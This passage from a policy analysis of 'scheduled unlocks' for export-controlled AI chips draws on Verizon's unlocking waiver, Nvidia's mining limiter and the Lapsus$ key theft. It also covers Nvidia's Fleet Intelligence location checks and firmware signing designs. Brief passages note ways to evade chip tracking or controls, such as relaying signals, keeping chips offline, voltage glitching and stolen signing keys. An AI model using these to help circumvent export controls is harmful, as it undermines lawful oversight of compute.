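The Rural Wireless Association had warned that other companies would ask for the same treatment. Appalachian Wireless, a small Kentucky company that leases some of Verizon's spectrum, did so in February 2026. Nobody opposed the request, and the FCC granted it in June, in a second 2026 order with the same title. The bureau said it would be odd to free Verizon from the rule while still applying it to a company using Verizon's own spectrum.

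Public Knowledge's warning about waiting out a condition therefore looks sound, although this was an easy case because Appalachian Wireless was subject to the rule only through its lease. The case still shows how one exception can justify the next. If the US relaxed its promise to one chip buyer, it might use the new terms as the standard for others.

The FCC proposed a 60-day limit for every company in 2024 but never adopted it, so there is still no industry-wide rule. SpaceX and several smaller providers asked in 2026 for automatic unlocking within 180 days, and three Republican senators supported the idea, according to Techdirt's *Corruption Showdown* (2026), which is highly critical of the waiver. Keith (2026) reports in *EchoStar, Consumer Groups Urge FCC to Require Phone Unlocking After 180 Days* that EchoStar and five other organizations made a similar request on November 30. The main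 proposal for restoring automatic unlocking is thus now 180 days, three times the old period.

### Did phones already sold keep the old date?

The FCC's waiver covered phones that customers activated on or after January 13, 2026, so phones already in use kept the 60-day limit. The date of sale made no difference. For a phone bought as a present in December and activated on January 14, the FCC no longer required Verizon to unlock it after 60 days.

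Verizon was more generous than the waiver required. Its prepaid brands kept the old terms for phones activated by January 19, iDrop News reports. For its other phones, Verizon's *Unlock my device* page lists a 60-day lock if they were bought before January 27, 2026, even if the customer is still paying for them. A list further down the page is less clear, because it also mentions full payment as a condition for automatic unlocking.

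PhoneArena's *Verizon customers paying off their phones early should prepare to be disappointed* reports a claim that a new 35-day wait after some early payments applied regardless of when the phone was bought. Verizon's page mentions this wait only in its terms for later purchases. The wait wouldn't affect an owner whose phone had already unlocked after 60 days.

An earlier change did affect phones that customers already owned. In February 2025, Patrick Roach bought an iPhone 16e from a store in Kansas and activated it on Verizon's network. He planned to pay for one month of service, wait until 60 days had passed and move the phone to another carrier. On April 1, Verizon began requiring 60 days of paid service, and it applied the new condition to his phone. According to FindLaw, Roach bought an unlocked phone for $643.93 and sued the seller of the locked one in small claims court.

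The judge ruled for Roach. She found that the new policy seemed to conflict with the FCC's rules and that changing the conditions after the sale had in effect changed the product he bought. She awarded him $410.40, the price of the original phone and a month's service, plus his court costs.

In the January order, the FCC bureau took the opposite view, saying that Verizon's change to its TracFone policy had not violated the 2019 waiver and was justified by Verizon's losses. That is hard to reconcile with the 2019 order, which required Verizon to unlock phones after 60 days with an exception only for fraud. A small claims decision doesn't bind other courts, so owners in Roach's position can't rely on getting the same result.

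### What a chip buyer could learn from the two cases

Intel's customers had to obtain a file for each new feature, so they depended on Intel keeping the program open. Verizon's customers didn't have to do anything, but their unlock depended on a rule that the FCC could waive and on Verizon, which profited from delay. Public Knowledge argues that locks help phone companies keep customers. Verizon may have been sincerely worried about fraud and also welcomed that effect. A government could likewise have mixed motives for delaying an AI chip unlock.

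Getting all the dated licenses on the day of sale would avoid Intel's problem, but Verizon's case shows that the contract also has to specify whether a chip's terms depend on when it was sold or when it was activated. Suppose a company buys 10,000 chips but has installed only 4,000 when the government changes its policy. The company loses its schedule on the other 6,000 if the new terms apply to chips activated after the change, as in the FCC's waiver, but loses nothing if they apply only to later sales. The difference could be large for AI chips, because a delay in getting electricity or finishing a building can leave them in storage for months.

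The buyer also needs to settle which days count toward an unlock. In April 2025, Verizon kept its 60-day waiting period but began counting only days of paid service. A chipmaker could similarly count only days on which a chip had an active support contract or had sent a report to the manufacturer. The step to 50% would still be set for "after one year", but a chip that met the condition on only half of all days would take two years to reach it.

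Compensation would probably help a chip buyer less than it helped Roach. He could buy an unlocked phone in a shop, and his award covered about two-thirds of its price. A foreign company whose chips stay locked at 50% may be unable to buy unrestricted ones at any price, because export controls are why it accepted locked chips. It may also have no court where it can sue the government that broke the promise.

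## Nvidia as holder of the keys: from the mining limiter to mandatory location checks

In 2021 Nvidia began selling graphics cards that slowed down when they mined cryptocurrency. The limiter had no end date, and Nvidia alone decided when to remove it, which it later did. These were consumer cards, and no government had asked for the limit, but it is the closest Nvidia has come to locking and unlocking compute on chips already sold.

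### The mining limiter

In early 2021, gamers struggled to find graphics cards because miners were buying them to earn Ethereum, a cryptocurrency then earned by running huge numbers of repetitive calculations. On February 18, Nvidia announced that its next card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would detect this work and run it at about half speed, while games would run normally. The same day, it announced a separate line of processors for miners, so the limiter also helped it sell different products to the two groups.

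Nvidia said the driver (the software a computer uses to operate the card), the chip and the card's firmware checked one another, so replacing one of them would not remove the limit. It also said it would not slow down cards it had already sold. In May 2021 it extended the limiter to three more models, but only on newly made cards.

The RTX 3060 went on sale on February 25. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia released a test driver for developers that lifted the limit on some of the cards. Nvidia said it had included internal development code by mistake and withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded copies. It changed the cards it made from May onward to require a newer driver.

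A similar mistake with a locked AI chip would be hard to reverse. Rollback protection would block the faulty firmware only once the owner installed a later version, and an owner who had just gained the missing 75% of capacity would have no reason to install one.

In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and stole company data. It threatened to publish the data unless Nvidia removed the mining limiter, and later demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source. Nvidia confirmed on March 1 that the intruders had taken employee passwords and proprietary information. The files they published included two certificates Nvidia had used to sign Windows drivers, and their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used the certificates to make malware look like Nvidia's software.

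Those certificates were not the root keys that Nvidia's chips use to check firmware, and there is no public evidence that the group obtained any of those keys. But the case shows that people who want an unlock may attack whoever can grant it. Nvidia's root keys would be a much more valuable target if they could release years of locked capacity in another country's data centers.

Independent developers had mining software running at full speed on the limited cards by May 2022, about 14 months after the first of them went on sale. On September 15, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. Nvidia removed the limiter in its driver of October 12.

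Owners who waited for Nvidia to lift the limit got full mining speed 27 days after Ethereum mining ended. Nvidia broke no promise, because it had never given a date. It kept the limit for as long as the limit served its purpose, and chip buyers should expect the same from a manufacturer that has made no binding commitment.

### Nvidia's promise not to build kill switches

In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits on China. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and to claims that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that allowed remote control.

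Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, gave a fuller answer on August 5 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that hackers and hostile states would find any secret way into a chip, and cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device to which the US government would have held spare keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned it. Reber also rejected the comparison some people had made between a kill switch and the feature that lets owners erase a lost phone, saying that phone owners choose and control that feature.

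A scheduled unlock fits this position better than a renewal scheme because it never stops a working chip. It would still put a limit in the chip that the owner couldn't remove. The owner would know about and accept the limit before buying, so it wouldn't be a secret backdoor, but Reber's objection to a single point of attack would still apply.

His promise also covers what Nvidia has built, but a buyer whose chips unlock over four years has to worry about what Nvidia could add. Nvidia could use its ability to sign firmware to install a kill switch, even if the chip was sold without one. The Chinese regulator could have found nothing wrong with the H20 it examined and still had reason to worry about the next firmware update.

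### From optional tool to condition of business

In 2025, Nvidia introduced a data center monitoring tool now called Fleet Intelligence. That December, it described the software as optional and said customers would install it themselves. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it "will require" the tool for neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The announcement did not include a start date.

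Fleet Intelligence lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and open source, monitors chip health, and uses cryptography to check for tampering. It estimates location from data sent by the servers and from communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

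The delay in a chip's reply puts an upper limit on its distance, because a signal in optical fiber travels only about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a chip a random number and times the signed reply. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. The round trip to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network is busy.

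The tool reports on chips and doesn't issue licenses or control how much work the chips may do. But Nvidia could easily make the tool's reports a condition of an unlock, for example by releasing each year's licenses only to owners whose chips had reported from the agreed country. An owner whose network failed, or who didn't want to send data to an American company, would then miss that year's increase in permitted compute.

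Nvidia made the optional tool compulsory for these customers in about a year, without a new law or any change to the chips. In his 2025 post, Reber wrote that Nvidia supported monitoring software that customers knew about and consented to. A neocloud in Malaysia can still refuse consent, but it may then be unable to buy more Nvidia chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with customers there, told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the tool if that helped get its sales approved.

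The requirement probably applies to a small part of Nvidia's market for now. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, about as many as the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one approved company hold in one country by the end of 2025.

### What Congress and the Commerce Department want from chipmakers

Nvidia announced the requirement while Congress was considering a bill to make location checks mandatory. Lawmakers introduced the bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). By December 9, the House had included the act in its final version of the annual defense bill, and Congress was on track to pass that bill within days, as The Business Times reported in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

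The text filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" in covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. If the act became law in December 2026 with that deadline, the requirement would have to begin by December 2027.

Under the committee's March version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), a "mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic inspections of the buyer's site. The department would choose among them. Rehman objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips out of the building, and that a year is too long to wait.

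The choice of mechanism matters a great deal for a scheduled unlock. Inspections would leave Nvidia's control over the chips unchanged, but regular location signals would probably require the chip to keep contacting a server run by Nvidia or the government, which could then withhold the server's replies.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond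 to the magazine's questions.

Foster wants the bill to pass and is describing private conversations, but his account is plausible because Nvidia already says its Fleet Intelligence tool can verify location for customers who cooperate. The association's doubts are more convincing about customers who don't cooperate, since a smuggler could keep a chip offline or try to relay its signals through another country.

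An early draft of the act, filed with the House Rules Committee in July 2025, suggested that chip security mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to American partners. This resembles the bargain behind a scheduled unlock, in which a buyer accepts controls in return for more compute. But the draft gave no amounts or dates, and described larger shipments only as a possibility.

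Another bill in the defense package, the AI Overwatch Act, aims to block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. If it took effect in December 2026, the ban would last until at least June 2028. A buyer couldn't plan around that date because the ban could last longer, whereas a scheduled unlock sets the latest date on which a restriction may end.

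The Commerce Department had already tightened its own rules in November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule, effective November 19, that requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not import. Martin reports that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a license because the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher risk of diversion there. Nvidia said it would implement the rules worldwide and urged Congress to write them into law.

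Rudometkin complained that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced more of them. A buyer with a scheduled unlock could face the same problem if each step needed a new export license. Even a buyer who got every chip license at the start would still be subject to a rule on using chips already in place.

### Huang's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. Senators questioned him about smuggling and Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that US prosecutors are investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

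*Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) says that no company can stop smuggling alone. It also says that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia must comply fully. That principle would require Nvidia to delay a foreign buyer's unlock if Washington ordered it to.

The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, wanted more control. He said that if advanced chips were going to China, the door must be locked and "the key must be thrown away". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that Scott also asked whether American companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". A scheduled unlock requires a government to give up some of its oversight in advance, and few senators on that committee would have wanted to do so in December 2026.

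### What Nvidia could do to a schedule

Suppose Nvidia has sold a chip with the four-year schedule from 25% to 100%, which allows 2.5 chip-years of work. The table gives an example of each way Nvidia could interfere and how much work the chip could then do in four years.

| Nvidia's action | Example | Chip-years in four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | The schedule runs as promised | 2.5 |
| Refuse | New firmware rejects every license after year two, so the chip stays at 50% | 1.75 |
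| Delay | Every step comes a year late | 1.75 |
| Rewrite | The steps become 25%, 30%, 40% and 50% | 1.45 |
| Charge | The owner has to pay again for each step | 2.5, at a higher price |
| Open early | The chip reaches 100% at the start of year two | 3.25 |
| Disappear | After year one, nobody supplies a file the chip needs for each step | 1.0 |

This owner would lose the same amount over four years whether Nvidia refused or delayed, but Nvidia could present a delay as a technical problem. An owner might wait months for a promised fix before concluding that none was coming.

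Nvidia could charge a high price for a step because the owner would have nowhere else to buy it. For an owner of 10,000 chips, going from 50% to 75% of full capacity adds as much as 2,500 unrestricted chips would. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, that capacity is worth about $44 million a year, and the owner would be better off paying almost that much than going without. A fixed-price contract would help only if the owner could enforce it.

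Nvidia already charges separately for some uses of its data center chips. Its virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual computers share one chip, runs normally at first without a license, then slows down until it obtains one. This is ordinary software licensing, because customers know about the slowdown when they buy the software and the chip still works without the software. Nvidia therefore has experience running licenses that limit performance in data centers.

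If Nvidia disappeared, an owner who already held all the licenses would be safer in one respect, because nobody could sign firmware that changed the dates. The exception would be if the root key had passed to a buyer of Nvidia's assets or to a thief, who could then sign such firmware.

### Sales and orders from Washington

Petrie wants regulators, not chipmakers, to decide who gets a license, because a chipmaker such as Nvidia earns more when more customers qualify and so has a financial reason to overlook doubts about them. A scheduled unlock removes most of these decisions, since the authorizer approves the whole schedule on the day of sale. Nvidia's commercial interests could still affect how it uses its control over firmware.

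Those interests are most likely to lead a chipmaker to favor early unlocking for the buyers its government most wants to restrict. Taking 10,000 chips from 25% to 100% adds as much capacity as 7,500 new chips, which would cost $225 million at $30,000 each. If the owner is free to buy more chips, Nvidia would rather sell new ones than unlock the old ones. If export limits prevent further sales, the unlock takes no business away from Nvidia and may keep a customer loyal until the limits change.

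Nvidia has used its influence to loosen rules before they became binding. The Business Times reports that in 2025 it led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed the Gain AI Act from that year's defense bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia now says it has always supported giving the United States and its allies the first and best access to chips. That position is compatible with opposing a law to enforce it, but it matters to foreign buyers because it places customers outside the United States and its allies lower in priority.

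Once a restriction is in force, Nvidia has much more to lose by defying it. Suppose secretly unlocking one buyer's chips would bring $1 billion in new orders, while getting caught would cost Nvidia $20 billion in lost export licenses and fines. The unlock would be worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught were below 5%. Nvidia could also face criminal charges, and employees would have to keep the secret for years.

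If Washington asks Nvidia for a delay, the buyer can make no comparable threat, because export controls may already block most of its future orders from Nvidia. Nvidia would therefore probably obey Washington, even if it privately favored the buyer and had argued for a looser policy.

Nvidia makes the chips, signs the firmware and supplies the tool that checks where the chips are. If a government relied only on Nvidia's data to detect early unlocks, its audit would depend on the company it was meant to check. Inspectors would therefore need their own way to measure a chip's speed.

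The people who make these decisions can also change quickly. Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November 2026, reportedly under board pressure over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Many of the managers who negotiated a four-year schedule would probably leave before it ended, and their successors may not feel bound by assurances that were not written into a contract or built into the chips.

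### Separating Nvidia from the schedule

If the US government orders Nvidia to delay an unlock, a technical remedy helps only by making Nvidia unable to comply. A separate authorizer key isn't enough, because Nvidia can still sign firmware that ignores the licenses.

Requiring a second signature on the firmware would do more. Caliptra, the open security design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia began developing together, lets a chip require signatures from both its manufacturer and its owner on its security firmware. If the schedule were part of that firmware, Nvidia couldn't slow it, nor could the owner remove it, without the other's signature. The two could still agree to an early unlock, so the restricting government would want a third signature, as under k-of-n approval.

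Caliptra is only a small part of the AI chip, though. Other firmware controls the chip's speed and power, and if the manufacturer were the only signer of that firmware, it could slow the chip without changing the schedule. To prevent this, the second signature would have to cover all the code that can reduce performance. Modern AI chips have a lot of such code, and Nvidia would be reluctant to let a customer veto changes to it.

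OpenTitan also divides control between the company that makes the chip and the organization that owns it. The owner can install its own keys and sign most of the software. But the maker still signs an early stage of the start-up code, which verifies the owner's software before it runs.

Because anyone can read these designs, a buyer could hire engineers to look for a hidden way to change the schedule. The buyer would also have to examine finished chips to check that the factory followed the design. Software can also be open in one layer and closed in the next. Nvidia published the source code of its main Linux drivers in 2022 but kept the firmware they load closed. Likewise, an owner can inspect the open-source part of Fleet Intelligence without learning how the chip's firmware would treat a year-four license.

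Outside auditors could inspect the closed firmware under a confidentiality agreement. They would read the source code, compile it themselves and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the file Nvidia signed. If the hashes matched, the owner could use attestation to confirm that its chips were running the audited version. The Open Compute Project already has a program in which independent security firms review firmware and publish reports that identify the version they examined.

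An audit covers only the firmware version examined, so Nvidia could sign a version with a slower unlocking schedule the day after the auditors left. To guard against secret updates, the chip could accept only firmware whose digest had appeared in a public log, ideally after a waiting period of perhaps 30 days. Auditors would then have a month to warn owners. The waiting period would also delay urgent security fixes, and it would not help an owner whom Nvidia or a government could pressure to install an update even after everyone had read it.

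### Firmware that nobody can change

The surest way to stop Nvidia from rewriting a schedule is to put the code that enforces it in permanent memory. That code could be as short as a flexHEG baseline that contains only the schedule. On the day of sale, the factory could burn a fuse to block any changes to the code.

In April 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw in the permanent start-up code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch game console. The flaw let people with physical access to a console run software that Nintendo had not approved. Because no update could change that code, neither company could repair consoles already sold, and Nvidia could correct the flaw only in newly made chips.

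A flaw like this in a scheduled unlock could open every chip of that model early or leave them all stuck at one step. Engineers could catch many errors in such a short program by running the clock forward through all four years before production. But attackers may find weaknesses that ordinary tests would miss, such as a way to disturb the chip's voltage at the right moment.

### What to leave in Nvidia's hands

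Nvidia should therefore keep some of its power over the firmware. It knows the chip better than anyone, and owners need its security fixes to protect their data and models. If the chance of discovering a serious flaw is 10% a year, the chance of discovering at least one during a four-year schedule is about 34%. An owner who had permanently blocked all updates would then have to choose between running a vulnerable chip and switching it off.

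One compromise is to fix only the schedule and let Nvidia update everything else. The permanent code would set the highest speed allowed on each date, so Nvidia could not unlock the chip early. Protecting the owner as well is much harder, because the circuits would need to guarantee that speed. A chip sometimes has to slow down to avoid overheating, and the permanent code can't easily distinguish a necessary slowdown from a deliberate one. The owner could detect a large slowdown by running the same test on some chips before and after each update, and could then refuse to install the update on the rest.

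A narrow power to repair chips could fix some failures of the schedule. Suppose a chip's clock battery dies in year two and the chip is stuck at 50% when year three begins. If Nvidia could restore the correct date with its signature alone, it could also sign a false date and unlock the chip early. The permanent code could instead accept a signature from a public beacon such as drand. The owner could then restore the date without Nvidia, but only if the beacon was still running.

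Nvidia would still have to repair hardware faults, such as a defective battery or a damaged connection. An owner could reduce this risk by buying spare chips at the start, with the same schedule already in them. If 2% of chips failed each year, the owner of 10,000 would need about 600 spares to cover the three years before the last step. That would add 6% to the cost of the chips, and the government would have to count the spares as part of the sale.
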